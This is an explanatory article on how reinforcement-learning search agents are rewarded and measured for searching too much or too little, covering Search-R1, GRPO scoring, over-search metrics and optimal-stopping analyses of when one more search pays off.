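# Charging AI agents for searches: the tradeoff between searching too much and too little

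## What is a search agent, and what does a search cost it?

A search agent is a language model that can send queries to a search engine and read the results before it answers a question. Without a search engine, a language model answers from internal knowledge, meaning whatever it can state correctly without looking anything up. That knowledge stops at the date of the training data and has many gaps before then. Searching fills some of the gaps, but it costs money and takes time, and the model could have answered many questions without it.

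Since early 2025, many researchers have trained search agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the agent's attempts at a question and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the score depends only on whether the final answer is right, there is no penalty for searching, and agents tend to over-search. They look up things they could already state, or keep searching after they have found enough. The obvious fix is to subtract points for each search call (a query sent to the search engine). An agent trained that way may under-search, stating something wrong from memory that a search could have corrected.

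Search agents grew out of a simpler technique called retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program fetches documents once and the model uses them to answer. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines the newer systems by the model's control over when to search, what to ask for, and how to use the results. Early search agents followed handwritten prompts or imitated example transcripts, whereas reinforcement learning needs only questions with known answers.

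### One question, step by step

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) includes a full trajectory, the record of one attempt at a question, with its reasoning, searches, results and answer. The question asks for the city and state where the singer behind a women's fragrance called "Curious" was born, so the agent must first identify the singer and then find the birthplace.

The agent first writes that it needs to identify the singer. Then it writes a query, "Curious fragrance information", between two markers that the surrounding program detects. The program pauses the model, runs the query, pastes the returned passages into the text, and lets the model continue. The passages name Britney Spears. After another line of reasoning, the agent sends "Britney Spears birthplace" and gets back an article that gives McComb, Mississippi. The agent now has everything it needs, but it sends a third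 query, "McComb, Mississippi location", and gets back the town's population and founding date before answering correctly.

Jin and colleagues call the third search self-verification and count it in the agent's favour. It could equally be over-search, because the second article had already given both the city and the state. But not searching at all would have been worse. A model they trained without a search engine attributed the fragrance to Beyoncé and answered Houston.

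The agent reasons, searches and reads in a loop until it gives an answer or reaches a cap on its actions, which Search-R1 sets at four by default. If the model writes neither a query nor an answer, the program inserts a sentence telling it to rethink. The prompt sets no penalty for these steps and includes the sentence "You can search as many times as you want."

### A reward for the final answer only

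Search-R1 uses an outcome reward, meaning one that depends only on whether the final answer is right. The agent gets 1 if its final answer matches the reference answer as a string, and 0 otherwise. It gets no separate reward for finding the right article or penalty for sending ten queries.

String matching can mark defensible answers wrong. One question in *Search-R1* asks for the title of the rock band Weezer's debut album. The agent found the article, wrote in its reasoning that the album is self-titled and often called "The Blue Album", and answered "Weezer". The reference answer was "The Blue Album", so the attempt scored 0. Scores on these tests therefore somewhat understate how often the agents are right.

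Jin and colleagues trained models of 3 and 7 billion parameters (later also 14 billion), which are small by current standards, on questions from two public collections. The search engine was a retrieval program that returned the three best-matching passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The researchers left the retrieved passages out of the training update so that the model learned only from text it had written itself. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 43.1% across seven test sets with this exclusion and 34.3% without it.

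The number of searches rose during training. That alone does not show over-search, because the reward rose too, and a model should search more as it learns to use a search engine. But nothing in the reward would have stopped the rise at the right point.

Much of the later work keeps this setup. *ReSearch* (Mingyang Chen and colleagues, 2025) appeared in the same month as *Search-R1* and likewise trained a model to search without any worked examples of reasoning. *One Policy, Any Budget* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) reuses Search-R1's retrieval program, training questions and 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and describes using that fixed copy as the standard protocol for such agents. Among the other descendants it covers, ZeroSearch replaces the search engine with a language model that imitates one, StepSearch and AutoRefine add rewards for intermediate steps, and OTC-PO and IKEA change the reward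 to cut redundant searches. The shared setup makes results fairly easy to compare, but many of them have the same weakness, because a frozen encyclopedia cannot test how an agent handles changing information.

### Scoring attempts against each other

A reward of 1 for a correct answer is a reason to change the model if it almost never gets the question right, but not if it always does. Training therefore compares each reward with a baseline. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the default method in Search-R1, trains a second model to predict the reward and uses the prediction as the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (Zhihong Shao and colleagues, 2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which takes less compute. It has the model attempt the same question several times and uses the group's average reward as the baseline. Many of the methods that charge for searches use GRPO.

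For an attempt with reward *r*ᵢ, the score is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where the mean and standard deviation run over the group. A positive score makes the text of that attempt more likely in future, and a negative score makes it less likely. Search-R1 uses groups of five, *DeepSeekMath* groups of 64. Four are enough to see what happens. Suppose the model attempts the fragrance question four times:

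| Attempt | What the agent does | Searches | Reward | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Recalls that Spears sells "Curious", looks up her birthplace, answers McComb, Mississippi | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| B | Looks up the fragrance, the singer and the birthplace, then checks three more times, answers McComb, Mississippi | 6 | 1 | +1 |
| C | Finds Spears, but gives the Louisiana town where she grew up | 2 | 0 | −1 |
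| D | Answers Houston from memory | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so both right answers score (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1 and both wrong ones score −1. Attempts A and B get the same score. (Attempt B would need a higher cap than Search-R1's four actions.) GRPO applies an attempt's score to every piece of text the model wrote in it, so the three pointless checks in attempt B get the same positive score as the query that found the birthplace. The formula averages over the length of each attempt, so a long attempt counts neither more nor less than a short one.

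If all four attempts are right, the mean is 1 and every score is zero. The model learns nothing from that group, whether the four attempts made four searches between them or twenty. So an outcome reward puts no pressure on the model to search less on questions it reliably gets right, where a search is most likely to be unnecessary. On harder questions, it encourages more searching whenever an extra search raises the chance of a right answer, even slightly. In *CARE-PO*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026) put this in economic terms, saying that rewarding only the final answer makes extra exploration rational.

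In *Acting Less is Reasoning More!*, Wang and colleagues (2025) start from the principle that, among correct answers to the same question, the one that used the fewest tool calls should score highest. They argue that training a model only on whether its final answer is correct leads it to overuse tools and may also make it rely less on its own reasoning.

### What a search costs

The most obvious cost of a search is the fee. Sun and colleagues give the example of Google's Custom Search service, which they say charges $5 per 1,000 queries beyond a free allowance, or half a cent per query. At the prices they found for the small models in their experiments, half a cent buys 20,000 tokens (word fragments) of output from Qwen3-4B and 100,000 from Llama-3.1-8B, so one search costs far more than all the text such a model writes in answering a short question. The comparison depends heavily on the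 model, though. If a model costs $10 per million output tokens, half a cent buys only 500 tokens, perhaps a page of reasoning, and an agent that reasons at length to avoid a search may save nothing. No one paid this fee in the Wikipedia experiments, where the search engine runs over a stored copy.

A search also takes time. The agent writes nothing while a query runs. In a two-step question, the second query depends on the first result and must wait for it, so the delays add up.

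The text a search returns also adds to its cost. Sun and colleagues counted tokens for three trained agents on three test sets and found that retrieved passages made up between 51.5% and 69.2% of the total. That text stays in the context, the running record that the model takes as input, and the model processes it again at every later turn. Ye and colleagues describe the cost of a call as compounding for this reason. Suppose each search returns 500 tokens, the most that Search-R1 allows. With one search, the model processes those 500 tokens once, when it writes its answer. With two searches, it processes the first result twice and the second once, for a total of 1,500 tokens. With six searches, the total is 10,500 tokens, 21 times as many as with one search. Serving software can store earlier computations and avoid much of this repetition, but the longer context still takes up memory and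 leaves less room for everything else.

Most methods that charge for searches ignore these differences and count calls. The count is easy to compute and hard to dispute, but it treats a search that returns one useful line the same as one that fills the context with junk. Sun and colleagues, who also budget by the count, list as a limitation that the real cost includes delay, money and load on the system.

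Finally, a search can make the answer worse. One question in *Search-R1* asks who directed a film that starred Steve Cochran and the actor who played the sheriff in the television series "Bonanza". The agent correctly identified the second actor as Ray Teal, searched for a film with both men, and got an article on Cochran that did not answer the question. Repeating the query returned the same article. The agent's fourth query contained the name of the director Sam Peckinpah, which none of the passages printed in the paper had mentioned. The search returned an article on Peckinpah, and the agent gave him as its answer instead of the correct director, Louis King.

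Jin and colleagues also varied the number of passages per search for the 7-billion model. The average score was 37.5% with one passage, 43.1% with three and 40.0% with five. They suspect that the additional passages were often irrelevant, which taught the model during training to make less use of what it retrieved. The drop from three passages to five suggests that more text can lower the score even when the model isn't penalized for retrieving it.

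### The test questions

Most experiments on search agents draw on the same seven collections of short-answer questions. Three contain mostly single-step questions, which one good search should be enough to answer. The other four contain multi-hop questions, which need facts from several places. The table gives the approximate size of each test set, from Sun and colleagues, and two scores from Jin and colleagues for the same 7-billion-parameter model, one after reinforcement learning without a search engine and the other after Search-R1 training.

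| Test set | Questions | Size | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (NQ) | Real Google queries, answers in Wikipedia | 3,600 | 29.7% | 48.0% |
| TriviaQA | Trivia | 11,000 | 53.9% | 63.8% |
| PopQA | Facts about obscure people and things | 14,000 | 20.2% | 45.7% |
| HotpotQA | Multi-step, with distracting paragraphs | 7,400 | 24.2% | 43.3% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Two steps across Wikipedia and Wikidata | 12,000 | 27.3% | 38.2% |
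| MuSiQue | Two to four steps, filtered to exclude shortcuts | 2,400 | 8.3% | 19.6% |
| Bamboogle | Handwritten, two steps, hard to look up directly | 125 | 29.6% | 43.2% |

The training questions also came from NQ and HotpotQA, so the other five datasets test whether the behaviour carries over. Bamboogle is so small that a single question moves its score by 0.8 points, and small differences on it mean little.

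The "without search" column is a rough guide to how much searching each test set requires. On TriviaQA the model answers more than half the questions correctly from internal knowledge, so an agent that always searches makes many unnecessary calls. On MuSiQue it answers only about one in twelve correctly, so an agent that seldom searched would fail nearly every question. These scores also depend on the size of the model. On TriviaQA, Jin and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter model scored 45.5% without search and their 14-billion-parameter model scored 62.6%. A search that a small model needs may be unnecessary for a larger one, so rates of over-search measured on these small models probably do not carry over to much larger ones.

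GAIA's tasks are long and require several kinds of tool. Ye and colleagues use 165 GAIA questions and give their agents live web search, page retrieval, a Python interpreter and a file reader, with a cap of 20 calls. A call can be to any of these four tools, so call counts on GAIA include more than searches. Before any training for efficiency, Qwen3.5 models with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters averaged 8.3, 8.3 and 10.7 calls per question and solved 27.5%, 40.2% and 51.3% of the tasks.

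## How are searching too much and searching too little measured?

Over-search and under-search depend on whether the agent would have been right without a search it made, or with a search it skipped. An accuracy score doesn't show this, yet most evaluations still report little else. A November survey, *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (2026), criticizes final-answer scores for leaving out how often a system searched, when it stopped, and which steps it needed.

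Counting search calls only partly measures over-search. *Search Wisely* (Wu, Zhang et al., 2025) compared the number of searches with the number of reasoning steps, or hops, annotated for each question in a test set. Search-R1 made more searches than hops on 51.2% of MuSiQue questions and 40.8% of Bamboogle questions. It got 83% of those MuSiQue questions wrong, against 69% of the ones where searches and hops matched. An agent that hasn't found the answer has a good reason to search again, so some of the extra searches probably followed failed searches and were not unnecessary.

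The measured gap between agents also depends on whether one counts search calls, queries or turns. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026), which covers larger models on longer tasks, the most accurate agent, GLM 5.1, made a median of 14 search calls, and the least accurate, gpt-oss-120b, made 33. The two differed by a factor of 1.6 in total queries but 3.0 in turns, largely because GLM 5.1 sent several queries at once.

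### One trajectory under four tests

Researchers have therefore tried to judge individual searches and questions. Four tests are in use:

- **The memory test.** Could the model have answered this one sub-question without the search? Wu and colleagues use it in *Search Wisely*, and a later paper by the same group, *HiPRAG* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), uses a variant.
- **The closed-book test.** Could the model have answered the whole question without any search? Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAAS*, use this one.
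- **The sufficiency test.** Did the agent already have enough evidence when it sent the query? Tang and colleagues describe this one too, though what they compute is a different matter (see below).
- **The removal test.** Could someone delete the call, or merge it into a neighbouring one, without breaking the chain of evidence behind the answer? Ye and colleagues use it to diagnose agents on GAIA.

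The measures can give very different results for the fragrance question from the previous section, on which the agent sent three queries. Suppose the model remembers where Spears was born but, without searching, would credit the fragrance to Beyoncé, as Jin and colleagues' search-free model did.

| Query | Memory | Closed-book | Sufficiency | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Curious fragrance information" | needed | not counted | needed | needed |
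| "Britney Spears birthplace" | over-search | not counted | needed | needed |
| "McComb, Mississippi location" | over-search | not counted | over-search | over-search |

The over-search rate for this trajectory is two in three by the memory test and one in three by sufficiency or removal. The closed-book test counts none of the three searches as over-searching, because the model fails the question without them. A strict judge could raise the removal figure to two in three by arguing that a single query for the birthplace of the singer behind "Curious" would have replaced the first two.

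The second query is hard to classify. The model already knew the fact, so the search added nothing to the answer. But the same model was wrong about the fragrance, and the table gives no evidence that it could tell which memory was correct.

### What the model could have answered from memory

*Search Wisely*, by Wu and colleagues, formally defines over-search as a search step whose answer the model could have derived from its internal knowledge and the steps before it. It defines under-search as a step without a search that leads to a wrong answer.

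To apply the first definition, they use a separate model, QwQ-32B, to split each trajectory into steps. They cut the trajectory off just before a query, append a sentence in which the agent says it will use its own knowledge, and let the agent continue. If QwQ-32B judges the new answer equivalent to the one the agent reached by searching, the step counts as over-search. For under-search, they give the sub-question of each non-search step to a stronger model, GPT-4o, and count the step if the agent's answer doesn't match GPT-4o's.

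The tests covered two 7-billion-parameter agents trained by reinforcement learning, Search-R1 and R1-Searcher, on four multi-hop test sets. Search-R1 could have skipped 27.7% of its search steps and R1-Searcher 20.2%. Search-R1 was wrong on 34% of the steps where it didn't search, and R1-Searcher on 63%. On questions where R1-Searcher never searched, its error rate was above 72%.

The 27.7% is a share of search steps, and the 34% is a share of non-search steps. An agent may take many more steps of one kind than the other, so the two percentages don't show that the problems are about equally large.

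A second weakness of the over-search rate is that it compares the agent's answers with and without a search but doesn't check whether either is correct. If a search returns nothing useful and the agent gives the same wrong answer it would have given without searching, the step counts as over-search even though searching was sensible. Conversely, if the model remembers a fact correctly but a misleading passage leads it to change its answer, the harmful search counts as necessary.

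*HiPRAG* uses a simpler test because the earlier procedure was slow and its added sentence might clash with the agent's reasoning. It sends the search query to the model as a standalone question, then asks another model whether the reply means the same as the conclusion the agent drew after searching. This is fast enough to run during training, but the model answers without the material the agent had already retrieved. As a result, the test doesn't flag a repeated query as unnecessary if the model can't answer it from memory.

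### Searching on every question, and after enough evidence

For the closed-book test, Tang and colleagues collect the questions a model gets right with the search engine switched off and report the share on which the agent searched anyway, counting one search the same as five. The set of questions changes as the model learns during training. They found that the share answerable without a search rose from 12.7% at training step 100 to 24.3% at step 300.

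They also trained an agent from scratch with an outcome reward and tracked how it searched. At the start, it answered from memory without searching in some attempts, but by step 50 it almost always searched. The share of redundant searches, which they define as searches sent after the agent had found sufficient evidence, rose throughout training and approached half. These results are the most direct evidence for the worry in the previous section.

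The size of the second effect is uncertain, though. In Tang and colleagues' final results, three outcome-trained models have average step-level over-search of 15.6%, 15.4% and 13.3%, far below half. The appendix suggests why. Its formula for the step-level ratio compares the model's own answer to a query with the retrieved documents, so, like *HiPRAG*, it tests the model's memory rather than whether the agent already had enough evidence. Perhaps the training curve follows the definition in the main text and the tables follow the formula, but the paper doesn't reconcile the two. Its step-level figures are best read as how often the model searched for something it already knew.

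*AutoSearch* (2026) tests how many searches are enough. In one experiment, it prompted a 14-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, to make a fixed number of searches, and counted the questions the model could have answered correctly before the last search. On Natural Questions, one search was enough for near-peak accuracy. On Bamboogle, accuracy peaked at up to three searches and then fell. Because the prompt fixed the number of searches, the experiment measures how much searching the questions need, not how well an agent would judge for itself when to stop.

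### Calls that a judge would delete

Ye and colleagues count the calls that a trajectory could have done without. They collected 221 trajectories on GAIA from Qwen3.5 models with 9 and 27 billion parameters, neither of which they had trained for efficiency, and had another model label each call as necessary or removable. Of these trajectories, 183 (82.8%) had at least one removable call, and those averaged 5.7 removable calls each. Overall, 68.0% of calls were removable. The share of trajectories with a removable call was similar for the smaller model (85.7%) and the larger one (80.2%), which Ye and colleagues take as a hint that the cause is how people train such models rather than any one model's competence.

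Ye and colleagues sort wasted calls into three forms. Some calls bring no new information relevant to the task, for instance because the agent rechecks a settled fact or splits one lookup across several queries. Others nearly duplicate an earlier call. In the third form, which they call an evidence gap, the agent ignores a useful clue it has found and searches elsewhere.

| Form | Share of the 183 trajectories | Wrong answers among them |
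|---|---|---|
| No new information | 90.7% | 42.2% |
| Repeated call | 63.4% | 68.1% |
| Evidence gap | 41.5% | 73.7% |

The most common form is associated with the fewest errors. This doesn't necessarily mean that repeated calls cause wrong answers, since a hard task will produce both, but it suggests that the number of calls is a poor measure of the damage. One trajectory from the 9-billion-parameter model shows all three forms. The task needed a World Bank table, and a link to it appeared in the results of six steps, but the agent never opened it. Only five of its 20 calls advanced the task, and it reached the cap without answering.

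Ye and colleagues checked the judge behind the 68% figure against a mechanical rule for near-duplicates. The rule picked out 1,307 of the 7,964 calls in a larger set, and the judge had marked 99.8% of those as removable. This is reassuring about duplicates, which are the easy cases, but there is no such check on the judgement that a call was aimless. The judge also knows what each call returned, while the agent had to decide before it knew. Some of the calls marked removable were reasonable to try even though they didn't help, so I would treat 68% as a ceiling on the share of calls a better-trained agent could avoid. The figure also isn't comparable with the 27.7% for Search-R1, because calls on GAIA aren't all searches.

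### Three rates for one method

HiPRAG, which rewards an agent for each sound decision to search or not to search, shows how much the choice of test matters. The *HiPRAG* abstract reports cutting over-search from over 27% to 2.3%. The 27% is the *Search Wisely* figure for Search-R1, from four multi-hop test sets and the older memory test. The 2.3% comes from seven test sets, three of them mostly single-step, and the newer test without context. For a like-for-like baseline, Wu and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with the same algorithm and output format but no reward for search decisions, and its over-search rate was 5.2%. Even the drop from 5.2% to 2.3% may overstate the improvement, because weighting the paper's rates for each test set by the number of questions gives about 3.5% for the baseline and 2.2% for HiPRAG.

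Tang and colleagues ran HiPRAG as a baseline for their own method and got much higher numbers:

| Test, on 7-billion-parameter models | HiPRAG | Outcome reward only |
|---|---|---|
| Memory test without context, Wu and colleagues | 2.3% | 5.2% |
| Step-level ratio, Tang and colleagues | 19.5% | 15.4% |
| Closed-book test, Tang and colleagues | 100% | 100% |

An agent that searches once on every question, however simple, scores 100% on the closed-book test, and HiPRAG agents come close to doing that. In Wu and colleagues' own runs with a 3-billion-parameter model, they averaged 1.01 searches per question on Natural Questions, 1.02 on PopQA and 1.01 on TriviaQA.

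The gap between 2.3% and 19.5% is stranger, because Tang and colleagues say their step-level ratio follows *HiPRAG*. On TriviaQA the two papers report 5.4% and 30.8%. The higher figure is easier to believe because Tang and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model answered 55.7% of TriviaQA correctly without searching, so an agent that looks up nearly every question should often be looking up things it already knows.

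The wording of the judge's instructions may explain part of the difference. Wu and colleagues ask the judge whether two statements "mean the same thing and convey the same core information". Tang and colleagues ask only whether two responses give the same core answer to the query. A bare query such as "Curious fragrance information" invites a rambling reply, which could easily contain the right name but fail Wu and colleagues' stricter comparison. This is a guess, and testing it would require applying both sets of instructions to the same trajectories.

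Wu and colleagues checked their judge against human labels on 200 trajectories, and it matched them on 98.3% of over-search decisions. But over-search was so rare that a judge that never reported any would have matched almost as often.

The percentage of search steps that are wasted can also mislead when agents search different amounts. HiPRAG and an agent trained only on outcomes each wasted a little over 0.4 searches per question. HiPRAG looks worse by Tang and colleagues' step-level ratio, at 19.5% against 15.4%, because it made fewer searches per question, 2.19 against 2.94. Baselines also vary between papers. Search-R1 with 7 billion parameters averages 1.25 searches per question in Tang and colleagues' results and 2.61 in *MetaRAG* (Qi, Liang and colleagues, 2026), so a method that halves the higher figure might save nothing against the lower one.

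### Is a wrong step always a missing search?

Under-search is harder to measure because it involves searches that didn't happen. Both *Search Wisely* and *HiPRAG* count incorrect steps that had no search as a proxy. This count also includes many errors that weren't caused by a missing search.

*HiPRAG* instructs its judge to check whether a step is factually accurate and whether its conclusion follows from its reasoning, and to count a failure on either as under-search. Suppose an agent has retrieved the birth years of two directors, 1921 and 1934, and wrongly concludes that the second is older. The judge would count this as under-search, even though the agent has all the evidence it needs and another search wouldn't help.

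Search can also fail. The agent that wrongly named Sam Peckinpah had already sent four queries without finding the film. Whether a fifth would have found it depends as much on the search engine as on the agent. The judge is given one step in isolation, so it relies on its own general knowledge. A judge with newer information could mark an agent wrong for correctly repeating something from its 2018 copy of Wikipedia.

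Wu and colleagues' measure of under-search deliberately excludes steps that are correct but incomplete, such as when an agent settles for half of what it needed. They argue that completeness depends on the agent's overall plan, and that penalising such steps would push agents towards over-search. This seems reasonable for a training signal, but as a measurement it misses agents that stop too early without saying anything false.

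Under-search rates are also unstable, because agents that search at almost every turn leave few non-search steps to judge. For one 3-billion-parameter baseline in *HiPRAG*, the rate is 0.0% on Bamboogle and 66.7% on both TriviaQA and MuSiQue, figures that probably rest on very few steps. HiPRAG training lowered the 7-billion model's average from 43.3% to 32.6%, but its rate on Bamboogle rose from 20.0% to 41.7%. In the human audit, the judge agreed with people 95.6% of the time. This agreement is more informative than it is for over-search, because wrong steps are common, but people who apply the same criteria will also count logic slips as under-searching.

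Qi and colleagues measure both errors without an outside judge. At each step they ask the model whether it can answer the question confidently, yes or no, and compare the probabilities of the two replies. Searching when "yes" is more likely counts as over-search, and answering when "no" is more likely counts as under-search. This takes little compute and treats both mistakes alike, but it measures whether the agent acts on its beliefs, which may be false. A model that is sure Beyoncé sells "Curious" and answers "Houston" has made no search error by this definition. To account for this, Qi and colleagues give no credit in training for a decision that matches the model's beliefs when the final answer is wrong.

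A direct check for under-searching would be to add a search at the failed step and see whether the answer comes out right. Tang and colleagues do something similar for whole questions, though only to decide which searches to penalise in training. They have the model try each question four times without searching and four times with searching, and they count a question as needing a search if every attempt without one fails and at least one attempt with one succeeds. They don't calculate an under-search rate from this, but it would be easy to do, and the rate would exclude errors that searching can't fix, at least at the level of the whole question.

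### A leaning towards calls before search training

*To Call or Not to Call* (Shi, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested six general-purpose models from the Qwen3.5, Gemma-3 and Ministral-3 families, with between 1 and 9 billion parameters. It used When2Call, a test of whether a model calls a tool when it should and holds back when it shouldn't. All six did well when a call was right and much worse when it wasn't, so their overall accuracy was between 55% and 70%.

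To find out why, they looked inside the models. They trained sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many separate features, and picked out the features that accompany calling a tool and those that accompany holding back. The difference in average strength between the two groups is the margin *m*. They then fitted

$$\Pr(\text{call}) = \sigma(\beta m + \beta_0)$$

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If only the balance of features mattered, β₀ would be zero, and a model with equally strong features on both sides would call half the time. In all six models β₀ was positive. The models were neutral only when the features for holding back were clearly the stronger.

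Shi and colleagues then shifted the models' activity by the amount that should cancel the offset. Accuracy on cases that needed no call rose by 4 to 17 points in five of the six models, and overall accuracy rose by up to 5 points, with little loss on cases that needed a call.

The intervention is better evidence of a leaning than the offset is. The point where *m* equals zero depends on which features the researchers chose and how strongly those features tend to fire, so it may not be the point where an unbiased model would be undecided. The correction worked on five models, which suggests that the leaning is real and partly separate from the model's assessment of the particular case.

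Ye and colleagues cite this result as a bias that exists before any training on long tool-use tasks and that training then compounds. This only loosely fits the curves in *SAAS*, where the model still answered some questions without searching at the start of the run but stopped doing so within 50 steps. For search agents on short questions, the outcome reward therefore seems to have caused most of the excess searching. Restraint also means something different in Shi and colleagues' data, where a model that holds back asks the user for missing information, such as the name of the song in a request to play music, rather than answering from memory. A model could be too quick to call a tool on an incomplete request and still be good at recognising the questions it can answer by itself.

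## When is one more search worth its price?

The tests in the previous section evaluate a search after the fact, but an agent has to decide beforehand, based only on probabilities. Let *p*(*n*) be the probability that the agent answers a question correctly after *n* searches, so *p*(0) is its probability of being right from internal knowledge alone. Let *a* be the price of one search, measured in right answers. At *a* = 0.1, ten searches cancel the reward for one right answer.

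A reward can charge this price in two ways. A flat price takes off *a* for every search, whether or not the answer turns out right. The expected reward after *n* searches is then *p*(*n*) − *an*, and one more search raises it only if

$$p(n+1) - p(n) > a$$

A correctness-gated price applies only when the final answer is right. A right answer earns 1 − *an* and a wrong one earns 0, however many searches came before it, so the expected reward is *p*(*n*)(1 − *an*). One more search raises it only if

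$$\frac{p(n+1)}{p(n)} > \frac{1 - an}{1 - a(n+1)}$$

At *a* = 0.1, a search under the flat price must add at least ten percentage points to the chance of a right answer to be worthwhile. Under the gated price, the first search must multiply that chance by at least 1.11, and the second by at least 1.13. Published reward formulas vary more than this, but most resemble one of the two.

The table works through an easy question and a hard one, both at *a* = 0.1.

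| | No search | One search | Two searches | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question, chance of a right answer | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.85 | |
| Expected reward, flat price | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.65 | One search |
| Expected reward, gated price | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.68 | One search |
| Hard question, chance of a right answer | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.10 | |
| Expected reward, flat price | 0.02 | −0.04 | −0.10 | Guess at once |
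| Expected reward, gated price | 0.02 | 0.054 | 0.08 | Search on |

On the easy question, the two prices lead to the same choice. On the hard one, the flat price makes an immediate guess the best choice, even though the guess has only a 2% chance of being right. Under the gated price, the first search is well worth making because it triples that chance to 6%. If each further search added another four points, the gated reward would peak at five searches.

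If each search really costs a tenth of a right answer, the flat price counts that cost correctly. Five searches cost half a right answer and add only a fifth of one. The gated price leaves out searches in failed attempts, even though someone still pays for them. Both rewards treat a bad guess as harmless, because they give a wrong answer the same zero as no answer. Rewards for abstention, covered in a later section, try to change that.

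### Errors that the price makes worthwhile

Suppose an agent answers some kind of question correctly 90% of the time from memory and 95% of the time after a search. Searching lowers the expected reward from 0.90 to 0.85 under the flat price and to 0.855 under the gated price, so the agent maximizes its expected reward by answering from memory. Over a hundred such questions, it will give ten wrong answers where it could have given five. The five extra errors are under-search, and they result from the reward itself rather than a training failure.

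The chance of being right can't exceed 1, so under either price a search can't be worthwhile once *p*(0) reaches 1 − *a*. At *a* = 0.1, an agent that already has a 90% chance of being right should never search, however good the search engine is.

Whether this is sensible depends on what a right answer is worth. If the only cost of a search were the half-cent fee that Sun and colleagues quote, a price of 0.1 would value a right answer at five cents. That may be fair for a trivia question but is far too low for a question about a drug dose. Decision theorists call the expected improvement in a decision from learning something beforehand the "value of information", and it grows with the stakes. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agents that can ask their user questions. Its method weighs the expected gain from asking against the effort it requires of the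 user, in settings from casual games to medical diagnosis. Using the same call price for every training question ignores these differences in stakes.

### Looking more than one search ahead

In the fragrance example, suppose the model knows neither the singer nor her birthplace. The first search finds the singer, and the second finds the town. The model's chance of answering correctly might be 0.05 without searching, 0.05 after one search, and 0.90 after two. The rule above would stop the agent at once, because the first search gains nothing. But after subtracting the flat price, two searches are worth 0.70, compared with 0.05 for guessing. The full rule therefore compares stopping now with the best later stopping point. The one-step version gives the right result only if each search gains less than the one before, which is often false for multi-hop questions.

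*Scores Are Not Decisions* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related choice, how many tools from a ranked list to give an agent before it starts. It shows that even a perfectly calibrated estimate of whether the agent already has enough tools can lead to stopping too early or too late, because the estimate leaves out the charge for the next tool and the chance that it will complete the set. Feng and colleagues train a small controller on the difference in payoff between stopping and the best continuation. In a live test on customer-service tasks, the controller cut the number of tools available to the agent from 7 to 4.4, with about the same success.

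Park, Cho and Lee (2025) use a similar method for retrieval in *Stop-RAG*. They let a system search up to its limit on every training question, then sample and score eight answers at each point. A network then learns the value of stopping and the value of continuing at each point. The value of continuing comes from the best later point, so a search that only helps two steps later still gets credit. Picking the best point in hindsight probably makes continuing look a little better than it is. On three multi-hop test sets, using these values to decide when to stop beat both a fixed number of searches and prompting the model to decide for itself.

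### Pandora's boxes

*Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) solved an economic problem of this kind. Pandora faces a row of closed boxes, each of which holds a prize of unknown size and costs a known fee to open. She can stop at any time and keep the best prize she has found. Weitzman gives each box a reservation price, the sure prize that would leave her indifferent between taking it and opening the box. Pandora should open the boxes in order of reservation price, starting with the highest, and stop once her best prize exceeds the reservation price of every closed box.

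If a box costs *c* to open and holds a prize *R* with probability *q*, and is otherwise empty, its reservation price is *R* − *c*/*q*. A search is a little like such a box. Suppose it settles the question with probability *q* and otherwise leaves the agent where it was, with a chance *y* of being right. With *R* = 1 and *c* = *a*, the reservation price is 1 − *a*/*q*, and the agent should search if *y* is below it. This condition rearranges to *q*(1 − *y*) > *a*, which is the same as the flat-price rule because *q*(1 − *y*) is the rise in the chance of a right answer.

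Thinking in boxes also shows what an agent gains by reading its results. In the easy question, the first search raises the chance of a correct answer from 0.60 to 0.80, which fits a search that settles the question half the time. The second search then adds nothing in half the cases and raises the chance from 0.60 to 0.70 in the other half, for an average of 0.85. At a price of 0.08 per search, an agent that always searches once nets 0.72 on average, and one that always searches twice nets 0.69. An agent that searches again only if the first search failed nets 0.73.

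The analogy fails in two places. Weitzman's boxes are independent, while an agent can search for Spears's birthplace only after an earlier result has named her. Pandora also never loses a prize she has found, whereas a misleading passage can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Weitzman lists both assumptions among the limits of his model and warns that the rule "does not readily generalize". The rule fits better when a program draws repeated answers from one AI model and keeps the best, because those draws are independent. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) covers this case.

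The threshold also depends on what happens after the agent stops searching. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that can hand a question to a person when its searches fail. Another search is worthwhile if it costs less than its chance of success times the savings from success, which are the person's fee and the wait for a reply. In the worked example, the agent keeps searching while it waits for the reply and stops once five searches have failed.

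### A measured curve

*When Should Multi-Round RAG Stop?* (Luo, 2026) measured something close to *p*(*n*) for the 7-billion-parameter Search-R1 on 200 HotpotQA questions, by having a frozen model answer with the passages the agent had retrieved so far. The lower rows apply the two prices, at *a* = 0.1, to Luo's accuracy figures.

| Searches | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 18.5% | 34.0% | 43.0% | 46.0% | 47.0% |
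| After a flat price | 18.5 | 24.0 | 23.0 | 16.0 | 7.0 |
| After a gated price | 18.5 | 30.6 | 34.4 | 32.2 | 28.2 |

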